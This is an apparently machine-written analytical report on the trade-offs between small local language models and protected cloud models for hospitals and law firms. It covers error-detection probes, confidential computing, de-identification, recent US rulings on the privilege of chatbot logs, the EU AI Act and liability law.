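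Alkiek and colleagues compared the answer probe with three standard signals of confidence: the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, the gap between its scores for the best two options, and the confidence marker that Self-REF trains a model to add to its answer. If the 10% of BBH answers with the lowest confidence on each signal go to a person, wrong answers remain on 4.9% of all questions with the probe, 7.6% with the word probabilities and 7.9% with Self-REF. The gap between options was undefined for 13% of the answers. Across three tests and two set-ups, the probe left the fewest wrong answers in five of six comparisons and was about one percentage point behind in the sixth.

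*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) suggests a smaller advantage. Combining hidden states with signals from the model's output raised AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another.

HARISSA is also slow to defer. Alkiek and colleagues used the same threshold for accepting a direct answer and for delivering a reasoned one, so the single-model system defers only after the model has tried both. A doctor waits about a minute and a half, on average, before the system defers.

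The shared threshold caused another problem on the server, where Alkiek and colleagues penalised delay more heavily. They chose thresholds by weighing speed against accuracy, and the system then deferred none of the questions in the two medical tests, although it answered 18.2% and 39.8% of them wrongly. An organisation that wants deferral as a safety measure should set the deferral threshold separately.

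Deferral also needs someone with the time and knowledge to answer. If a hospital's staff asked 1,000 questions like those in MedQA each day, 87 would go to a person. If the only person available is the doctor who asked, that doctor has to look up the answer, which saves no time but is still safer than getting a confident wrong answer.

### Passing hard questions to the cloud

The usual remedy for a weak local model is to pass difficult questions to a stronger one in the cloud. A router chooses a model based only on the question. A cascade has the weaker model answer first and passes the question to the stronger one if that answer gets a low score. FrugalGPT is a cascade, but Alkiek and colleagues tested it only with local models.

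Both designs give up the privacy that led the organisation to run a model locally. If a clinic used the cloud for every MedQA question on which HARISSA rejected the direct answer, it would send nearly three in ten questions off site. These might well include the most unusual cases, whose patients are easier to identify even without names.

A system can choose between a local model and a cloud model by how sensitive a question is instead of how difficult it is. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes an app for psychiatrists with a private mode, which runs a small model on the device, and a cloud mode. The clinician picks the mode, and the app recommends the cloud for general, non-sensitive tasks where speed matters. This protects patients' conversations if clinicians choose correctly, but a difficult question about a particular patient still goes to the small model.

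*Ask Without Telling* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a small local model queries a cloud model without revealing the purpose of the task. In medicine, a correct answer can depend on the same details that identify a patient, such as a rare disease or an unusual combination of drugs.

If the cloud is unavailable, an organisation can still ask one model for a quick answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and use the quick one only if the reasoned one is late. Barazandeh and colleagues tried this with recorded answers and found a small gain over the better single method, but it cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive. On a phone, writing two answers at once would also slow both down.

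### Questions the probes have not seen

Alkiek and colleagues trained and tested their probes on questions from the same sets. A clinic's questions would differ, and probes often work less well on questions unlike those they were trained on. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them unchanged on two others. The best probe for Gemma 2 2B had an AUROC of 0.81 on the original set and 0.74 and 0.65 on the new ones.

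How well a probe transfers seems to depend on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. On a new question set, probes for Llama 3.2 3B kept about 81% of their advantage over simple guessing, but the advantage collapsed for the Qwen and Gemma models. Kazei also warns that a probe may only be detecting question types that are usually hard. On one set, the probe for the Qwen model was at most about three percentage points better at predicting correct answers than a classifier that used only features of the question.

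The subject may also affect how well a probe works. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe trained on school mathematics worked almost as well on olympiad problems. Aiersilan's high scores for probes on 4-bit models don't settle the question, because that study also trained and tested each probe on the same set.

All three of HARISSA's tests were multiple-choice, so they may overstate how much a looser time limit helps with open questions, where reasoning is unlikely to supply a fact the model never stored. A clinic that wants to use HARISSA would need to collect a large set of its own questions, grade the model's answers, train the probes on some of them, and use the rest to check how many wrong answers still reach its doctors.

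## Confidential cloud computing as an alternative to a small model

A clinic or law firm with confidential data can often use a cloud model instead of a small one. American and European rules on health data, and American rules on lawyers' duties, generally allow this if the provider accepts strict conditions. If a contract doesn't protect the data enough, confidential computing can keep the provider from reading it.

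### What the rules require

The main American law on health data, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds most hospitals, doctors and health insurers. They may have an outside company process patient data only after it signs a business associate agreement. This contract commits the company to use the data only for agreed purposes, protect it, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. Alkiek and colleagues cite OpenAI's agreement as an example.

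Such agreements usually cover a provider's business products and exclude personal accounts. A doctor who pastes a patient's note into a personal chatbot account therefore generally violates HIPAA, even when using the same model through the hospital's contracted account would be allowed.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a contract with any company that processes personal data for someone else. To process health data, an organisation needs a further legal ground, such as providing care. Transfers outside the EU must meet another condition, which a contract can't always satisfy. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States, partly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. The EU approved a replacement in 2023, and a hospital can also choose a provider that processes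 the data in Europe. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that American companies control abroad.

Lawyers have a separate duty of confidentiality, and the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) how that duty applies to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. The opinion's strictest requirement is that lawyers get a client's informed consent when they use "self-learning" tools. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* explains that the output of such a tool could directly or indirectly disclose information about a client. A general sentence in the firm's engagement letter doesn't count as informed consent.

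A provider's agreement not to train on a firm's inputs removes most of this risk, but the lawyer still has to find out who can see the data and for how long. Katten quotes stricter advice from California's state bar that a lawyer "must anonymize client information" before using a generative AI tool.

A hospital that uses a confidential cloud service should expect to sign the same kind of agreement as for an ordinary one. This is because the US health department, in its 2016 guidance on cloud services, treats a company that stores encrypted patient data as a business associate even if the company can't decrypt the data.

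### Court rulings on conversations with an AI assistant

Even if a lawyer or client is allowed to use a cloud model, the other side in a lawsuit might later demand the conversations. American law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. In 2026, courts began to decide how these protections apply to chatbots.

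In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that neither protection applied. Bradley Heppner, a businessman accused of defrauding investors, had used Claude on his own initiative to write reports on his possible defence, and federal agents seized about 31 documents containing these exchanges. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the documents weren't privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff also held that Heppner gave up any privilege in information from his lawyers by typing it into Claude.

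The judge left open the possibility that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant or interpreter sometimes does.

Other courts have given chatbot conversations more protection as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also from February 2026, a federal court in Michigan held that someone loses this protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. The court reasoned that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person, according to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI Assisted Litigation Work Product*. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) reports that in June a Texas judge privately reviewed a company's ChatGPT conversations, then agreed with the Michigan court and expressly rejected the New York court's view. A day later, Justice Fischer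 protected another litigant's AI logs and distinguished Heppner's case because it was criminal, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records, Ruling AI Logs Are Protected* (2026).

The chatbot users in these cases were parties to the dispute, not lawyers with a business account. Commentators disagree about how broadly the New York ruling applies. National Law Review argues that the ruling depended on the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either would change the analysis. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Both can be right, because a better contract makes the conversation more confidential, but the chatbot is still not a lawyer.

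The most useful ruling for someone choosing a service is *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, wanted to analyse its confidential documents with AI. The court protected his own AI-assisted work but barred both sides from entering confidential documents into an AI platform unless the provider's contract:

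- forbids it to store or use inputs to train or improve its model
- forbids it to disclose inputs to third parties, except where the service can't run without them and they accept equally strict duties
- lets the user have all confidential information deleted on request

The user must also keep written proof of these terms. The court acknowledged that its order would rule out most, if not all, free and cheap AI services, and that a person without a lawyer probably couldn't afford the business versions.

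Keeping files on one's own computer doesn't keep them private if a cloud service can read them there. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, decided by a federal court in Kansas on 2 December 2026, the defendant had given OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent that works with files on the user's computer, access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential documents. He argued that he had never uploaded anything. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the judge still found that he had violated the order protecting those documents. An organisation that wants local processing has to check where the model runs as well as where the files are.

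### How Private Cloud Compute works

A contract limits what a provider may do with data it can read. Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone's own model, aims to make reading the data technically impossible for the company that runs the servers. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone prepares a request with the data needed for the task.
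2. Each server has hardware that computes a fingerprint of the software the server is running and signs it with a secret key. The phone compares the signed fingerprint with those of the releases that Apple has published. This check is called attestation.
3. If the fingerprint matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can decrypt it. It sends the request through a relay that hides its internet address, with an anonymous token that shows it may use the service.
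4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer for the phone and deletes the data.

The fingerprint is a number that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. If Apple secretly added an instruction to copy every request, the fingerprint would no longer match a published release, and phones would not send any requests. If Apple published the altered release, outsiders could find the instruction.

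Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists two further requirements. Nobody, including Apple's engineers, may have special access to a running server, and an attacker must not be able to single out one user's requests. The relay and the anonymous token, which Carroll describes as ways to reduce the link between users and their requests, help meet the second requirement. An attacker who controls one server can't direct a particular politician's requests to it without knowing which ones they are.

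Outside researchers can inspect the published software and test live servers in a special research mode. Apple also commissioned a conventional audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. According to Apple (2026), the audit covered the controls over the Private Cloud Compute "provisioning system" from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit period ended before Apple announced that it would use Google's data centres.

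### The move to Google's data centres

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings. Apple then extended it to Nvidia graphics processors in Google's cloud for the most demanding requests. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri assistant uses a model in Google's cloud with 1.2 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as Apple's basic on-device model. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up 600 GB, too much for a phone's memory, but the user keeps much of the privacy of local processing.

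In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google describe the hardware. TDX, a feature of Intel's processors, isolates a virtual machine, a software-defined computer within a server, from the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell processors extend the isolation to the hardware that runs the model, and Google's Titan chip checks the machine as it starts. Apple and Google also published the code of the host software, which manages the virtual machines, so that outsiders can examine it.

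Apple adds two safeguards to this isolation. It records all the Google hardware in the system in a ledger that allows entries to be added but not changed. For any component that could leak users' data, security hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify the software. If each vendor's hardware had a 1% chance of being compromised and the two risks were unrelated, the chance of both being compromised would be one in 10,000. A flaw common to both would make the risk higher.

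Apple said in June that the Google-hosted service would get its full set of protections only gradually during a summer preview. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose price, capacity or regions.

Google and Meta have built similar systems for their own products. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, lets WhatsApp users summarise messages that Meta can't read. These services show that the approach works for large numbers of consumers, but a hospital can't simply send them its patient files.

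An organisation can instead rent a confidential machine and run an open-weight model on it. InfoQ reports that Google has begun offering such machines with Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 processors, which are cheaper than the H100s that earlier services used. Each processor has 96 GB of memory. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, leaving 36 GB for the text it is working on. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need at least 17 of these processors for its weights alone. A small firm that rents one processor can therefore run a much larger model than a gaming card could, but not a frontier model.

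### The cost in speed and money

Confidential computing slows a model only slightly. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, measured an overhead below 7% for most typical requests on Nvidia's H100 in 2024. The overhead was close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that confidential computing reduced the H100's output by 4% to 8%.

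The overhead is small because most of the work happens inside the graphics processor, where the data doesn't need to be encrypted again for every calculation. Encryption slows the traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor, but once the model has loaded, this traffic is mostly short pieces of text.

A 4% to 8% loss of speed would lengthen the local medical model's 81-second reasoned answer to about 84 to 88 seconds. That delay is minor compared with what the user loses by switching from a large model to one that fits on a phone.

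The price per question depends mostly on how busy the machine is. If a protected processor cost $5 an hour, a clinic that rented it for 10 hours on 250 days a year would pay $12,500, however many questions its staff asked. Providers of ordinary cloud models share their machines among many customers and charge by the token. A confidential service can also share machines, as Apple's does, but a small organisation that rents its own machine pays for idle time.

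### The trust that remains

A user of a confidential service has to trust the hardware makers instead of the data centre's staff. If Intel or Nvidia made a mistake in a chip, or someone stole the keys used to sign attestations, an attacker could make an unprotected server look protected. Attestation also proves only which software is running. That software could still have an undiscovered security flaw, and the model could still invent facts.

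In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected processors. With these keys, the team could forge proof that a machine was protected, which also undermined the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors. The chip makers generally consider physical attacks outside the scope of these features. A data centre's guards and cameras make such an attack hard for a stranger, but the cloud provider controls them, so the customer still has to trust the provider, which confidential computing was meant to avoid.

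Governments pose a different risk because they can demand data that a provider holds, and a court can override a promise to delete it. In May 2025, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers and so has no old conversations to hand over. A government could still order a provider to change its software and record future requests, but in Apple's design the company would have to publish the change before phones would accept it.

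Storing no data can also cause problems. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors assessing a company's conduct to ask whether its records allow a reliable account of what its AI did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo names zero data retention as an arrangement companies should be able to justify, though it creates no new legal duty. A company can meet both privacy and record-keeping demands by logging prompts and answers on its own servers while the provider keeps none.

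### Removing names before sending

An organisation can also remove identifying details from a document before sending it to an ordinary cloud model. HIPAA allows a hospital to do this without a business associate agreement if it removes 18 kinds of identifiers and has no reason to believe the remaining information could identify the patient. The identifiers include names, phone numbers, every postcode digit after the third and all dates except the year. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small.

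European law is stricter. Data usually remains subject to the GDPR when a hospital replaces names with codes, because the hospital can reverse the replacement. However, in September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such data might not count as personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

A few details are enough to identify a person. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of postcode, date of birth and sex is unique for 87% of Americans. Luc Rocher and colleagues calculated in 2019 that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Free text reveals more than a list of fields. In a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues, language models inferred personal attributes such as location and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

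Software that removes identifiers also misses some. If a hospital sends 10,000 notes with 20 identifiers in each, a program that catches 99% of the identifiers leaves 2,000 in the notes.

How much accuracy is lost by removing identifying details depends on the task. The small model that learned to date bleeding from head-scan reports did nearly as well as GPT-4o. Both worked with de-identified reports, but a patient's name is no help in dating a bleed. Removing dates matters more. If a note records that a patient started a blood thinner on 3 March and bled on 9 March, removing everything but the year hides both the order of events and the six days between them. Software can preserve this information by replacing the dates with "day 0" and "day 6".

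If a program replaces every name in a witness statement with the same blank, the text the model receives no longer shows who instructed whom. Consistent labels such as "Person A" solve that problem, but they make it easier for a reader who knows the story to identify Person A.

A small local model can remove private details from a question before sending it to a stronger cloud model. Li Siyan and colleagues tested this in 2024, with the local model using the cloud model's reply to write the final answer. Their best version gave a high-quality answer to 85.5% of the questions and leaked 7.5% of the private details. This may be a worthwhile trade-off for someone asking how to word a complaint, but a hospital would regularly disclose private details without anyone's approval.

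### A law firm with a privileged file

Suppose a firm with ten lawyers has a 1,500-page file of letters, contracts and notes from a client facing a lawsuit. The lawyers want a timeline and a list of contradictions. The file has about a million tokens, and the model must process it ten times and write 100,000 tokens in all.

At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, this would cost $80 for input and $4 for output. The table is based on an assumed price of $5 an hour for a protected processor and an assumed job length of 20 hours.

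| | Contracted cloud model | Confidential cloud model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of model | Frontier | About 120 billion parameters | About 30 billion parameters |
| Who outside the firm could read the file | The provider, within the contract's limits | Nobody, unless the protection fails | Nobody, unless someone breaks into the firm's network |
| What the firm has to arrange | A contract and perhaps the client's consent | A contract and software that checks the server | Hardware, updates and security |
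| Cost | $84 | $100 | Up to $2,500 for a graphics card that the firm can reuse |

The amount of text a model can read at once matters more here than the difference in cost, which is less than a lawyer might charge for a day's work. *Privacy vs Power*, by the software company Galois, describes a 2025 project in which the company's local set-up could handle at most about 60,000 tokens, and only with an even smaller model. With that limit, the firm would have to divide its file into 17 parts, and the model could miss a contradiction between a letter in the second part and a contract in the fifteenth. Newer models and graphics cards may be able to handle longer texts.

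For most files, the contracted model is the best choice if the contract meets the Colorado court's conditions. The firm should also ask for zero retention, because otherwise Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days, when someone could demand it. A lawyer who uses the model for a client is in a much stronger position than Heppner was, although the firm can't yet cite a ruling that settles the matter. Explaining the tool to the client and getting written consent take little effort and avoid an argument later.

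The confidential cloud makes sense if the client fears the provider itself, for example because the provider is the opponent in the lawsuit or does business with the opponent. The firm still needs contractual safeguards, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado required "regardless of the sophistication or apparent trustworthiness of the tool". It also needs someone who can verify the attestation, because a rented machine doesn't come with the automatic verification that an iPhone performs.

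The local model is the right choice if the client refuses to let any outside company handle the file, or if a court order forbids it. Even then, lawyers can put general questions about the law to a frontier model without mentioning the client, and use the local model to search and summarise the file, where the answers are in the text. The Colorado order expressly allows uses of AI that involve no confidential information. This division matters because small models make up the most when they answer questions about statutes and court rulings without a source text. Lawyers still have to phrase their questions to the frontier model carefully, since a very specific one could reveal their strategy.

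### Who still needs a local model

People without a reliable connection can't use any cloud, however well it protects their data. They include paramedics in remote areas, ships' doctors and field workers after an earthquake. If they have only a phone or a laptop, they have to use a small model.

Some organisations deliberately isolate their networks. Galois's client was a government contractor with classified information, so it could not use ordinary cloud models. An intern at Galois tried using local models to turn a written description of a system into a simulator. In early tests, cloud models could read a document's diagrams and the text inside them, while local models with 70 billion parameters could only describe the diagrams' shape. Even a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1 would have needed at least five graphics cards costing $10,000 or more each. Galois concluded that supervising the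 local models took at least as long as writing the code by hand, and built tools to help human programmers instead.

Government-approved cloud services for such data existed, but the intern couldn't get an estimate of when access would be possible, and found them more expensive, more outdated and slower than the usual ones. Since 2025, Google has also sold versions of Gemini that run on a customer's premises without an internet connection. An isolated network thus rules out the ordinary cloud, but organisations need a small model because of their budget or the wait for approval.

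Public bodies that are barred from using foreign providers also have alternatives to a small model. A European ministry that cannot buy from an American company can use a domestic provider or run a large open-weight model in a national data centre. The restriction forces it to use a small model only if it cannot afford the hardware and no domestic provider offers the service.

Confidential cloud computing is harder to adopt for organisations with too few staff to negotiate a contract, such as some rural hospitals. But these hospitals may also have nobody to secure a server, install updates and test a model, which they would need to do to run a small model themselves. A shared contract negotiated by a regional health authority or hospital association would probably serve their patients better than a small model on a poorly maintained server.

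Individuals have no such association to support them. Someone in Morgan's position, with a confidential file and no lawyer, can't afford the contract that the court requires. A small open-weight model on his own laptop sends nothing to any provider, so it seems to meet the purpose of the order. It may be the only AI he can safely use on those documents.

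## What the law requires of a weaker model

The European Union's AI Act bases its accuracy rules on what a system is for, and makes no allowance for a model that is less accurate because it has to run on a local machine. Its separate rules for model developers depend largely on how much computing went into training, so the developer of a small, error-prone model may have fewer duties than the developer of a large, reliable one. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation for injuries from defective software, and it does not allow confidentiality or a tight budget as a defence.

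### Accuracy duties depend on the use

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can enter this category in two ways, according to Schnurr (2026), whose paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* comes from a think-tank series that Apple and Microsoft supported. The system can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does. Or its purpose can be on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

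Neither test depends on the model's size or location. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it runs on a laptop or in a data centre, while a phone's notification summaries are not high-risk, however often they are wrong. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) give practical examples for borderline cases, but the Commission published them in May as a draft for comment.

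Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy for as long as it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The provider is the company or person that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

The article sets no minimum accuracy score. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider therefore doesn't have to use the best model available, but it can't justify a poor one just by publishing its error rate. Most of the Chinese hospitals that installed DeepSeek disclosed no test results, whereas a European provider of a high-risk system would have to give its users accuracy figures.

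The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets small companies submit simpler technical documentation and run a quality management system suited to their size. They must still meet the same accuracy requirements and the same level of protection.

The same regulation postponed the duties on high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now as follows:

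| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Helping staff learn about AI | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems with a listed purpose | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
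| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already in use when the rules take effect for it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Developers' duties depend on training compute

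A separate part of the Act covers developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, as the main test. A model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. If it took more than 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models.

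A common estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The table shows three invented models and two real ones.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented small model | 0.5 billion | 18 trillion | 5.4 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
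| Invented phone model | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| Invented large model | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk |

Training compute is a poor guide to how much knowledge a model contains. The full R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for one of R1's distilled versions, but the two took almost the same amount of compute to train and fall into the same class. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities.

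A model with half a billion parameters would need about 33 trillion training tokens to reach the lower threshold. The developer of a model below that threshold normally has no duties under this part of the Act. After 4-bit compression, 96% of the packages that a coding model of this size suggested did not exist.

Developers of models above the lower threshold must document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model free of charge under an open licence don't have to provide the documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for such risks, reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

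A hospital that moves from a frontier cloud model to a small open-weight one may therefore switch from a developer that has to report serious incidents to one that only has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The difference is partly deliberate, because the extra duties address dangers that come from great ability, such as help with cyberattacks, while the Act deals with ordinary errors through the rules on high-risk uses. But if the use isn't high-risk, neither set of rules limits how often the model may invent something.

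### Quantizing or fine-tuning someone else's model

When a developer quantizes its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. Anyone else who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk.

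Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both limits. Suppose a hospital trains a 12-billion-parameter model on 2,000 scan reports of 500 tokens each, going through them three times. The training processes 3 million tokens and takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations, roughly 150,000 times less than the lower limit. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then they have to document only their own changes.

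Plain rounding to 4 bits involves no training, so it is also far below the limit. Quantization-aware training does require computing, but to reach the limit it would need about a third as many tokens as the original training, or 6 trillion for Qwen2.5-32B.

The compute test therefore does not cover rounding, the change that did the most damage in the coding experiments. The Commission justifies its limit by the large amounts of new training and data involved, and rounding adds neither, though a compressed model that has lost much of its ability has arguably changed "significantly". For now, someone who uploads a 4-bit copy of a model has no duty under these rules to test it or publish its error rate.

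### Apple's on-device model

AI Forensics, which measured invented associations in summaries by Apple's on-device model, argues that the Act also applies to this model. According to The Decoder, the organisation believes the model passes the threshold for general-purpose AI and could qualify as posing systemic risk because so many people use it.

The first claim is plausible. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens takes 10²³ calculations, and the Commission's guidelines also cover models that a company builds into its own products. The second claim is more doubtful, because the same model would need over 550 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its impact is equivalent, and its number of users is one of the criteria. But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and a phone-sized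 model lacks those abilities.

AI Forensics adds that Apple hasn't signed the voluntary code of practice and benefits from a two-year transition period. That period covers only models on the market before 2 August 2025. If Apple's third generation of models, released in September 2026, came from a new large training run, its duties already apply. Those duties would require Apple to document the models but not to produce an error rate for their summaries.

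### American rules on clinical decision support

In the United States, software that helps doctors make decisions needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if it counts as a medical device, and not every device does. A law from 2016 excludes some of this software, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet four criteria:

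- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

None of these criteria concerns the model's size or where it runs. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the guidance didn't greatly loosen the rules.

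The fourth criterion is hard to meet for any model that answers from its weights, because a doctor can't inspect a fact stored there. A small model that quotes the relevant line of the patient's record may meet it more easily than a large one that gives only a conclusion. The exclusion is harder to use for urgent decisions, because the FDA has long held that a clinician making one has no time to review the reasons. Software for such decisions is therefore usually a device.

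The guidance defines which software is a device, and other FDA rules govern changes to devices. If the software isn't a device, its manufacturer can compress or replace the model without FDA review, as long as the new version still meets all four criteria. If the software is an FDA-cleared device, the manufacturer must make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

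Replacing a large model with a small one could easily do so. Compression is less clear-cut, because 8-bit versions often perform almost as well as the original, but 4-bit versions of small models often don't. The manufacturer has to assess the effect and record its reasons. It can also ask the FDA to authorise a planned change in advance by describing the change, how it will test the new version and what results it will accept.

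### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. If a lawyer loses a client's case by citing a ruling that a model invented, the client has to rely on contract or negligence law.

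A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The existence of a better product isn't enough to prove a defect, so a patient can't win just by showing that a frontier model would have given the right answer. But a manufacturer can't make an unsafe product safe by warning that it may make mistakes.

None of the usual reasons for choosing a small model is a defence in itself:

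- **Privacy.** A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with the law. It would have to show that the law required the defective feature. This is difficult when data protection law would have allowed a contracted cloud service, a confidential one or a larger local model.
- **Cost.** The directive has no defence for lack of money. A manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that this depends on the objective state of knowledge, not on what one manufacturer knew. The tendency of language models to invent facts is well known.
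- **Device limits.** These can affect how much safety people expect. Few would expect a phone's message summary to be reliable enough for choosing a drug dose. If a company sells a phone app for exactly that purpose, however, the phone's small memory won't excuse a wrong dose.

A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm. Once the AI Act's accuracy duties apply, a company that ignored them will therefore be easier to sue. The manufacturer can still try to rebut the presumption.

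### A hospital replaces its cloud model

Suppose a public hospital in the EU uses a company's program that reads emergency patients' notes and suggests how urgent each case is. The program is certified as a medical device and sends the notes to a cloud model. To keep the notes in the building, the hospital's IT staff switch the program to an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, and use it for the same task.

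The hospital must retest the program because it replaced the cloud model. Under EU medical device law, which already applies, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. The company tested the program with the cloud model, so its results don't cover the new one. EU law has an exemption for devices that hospitals make for their own use, but only under strict conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs.

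The AI Act will add a similar rule. Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a system becomes its provider and needs a new assessment, although tests of unaffected parts can be reused. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a software company makes a substantial modification when it replaces the model in its own product. The hospital's case is clearer, because the company neither planned for nor tested the local model.

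If the company promises 90% accuracy in its instructions but the hospital measures 84% on 400 past cases, the hospital can no longer rely on the promised figure and has to show that 84% is appropriate. Even a result of 90% wouldn't be enough to show that the model is appropriate, because more of its errors might now involve the most urgent patients. In the test on American emergency records, one fine-tuned local model missed most such patients.

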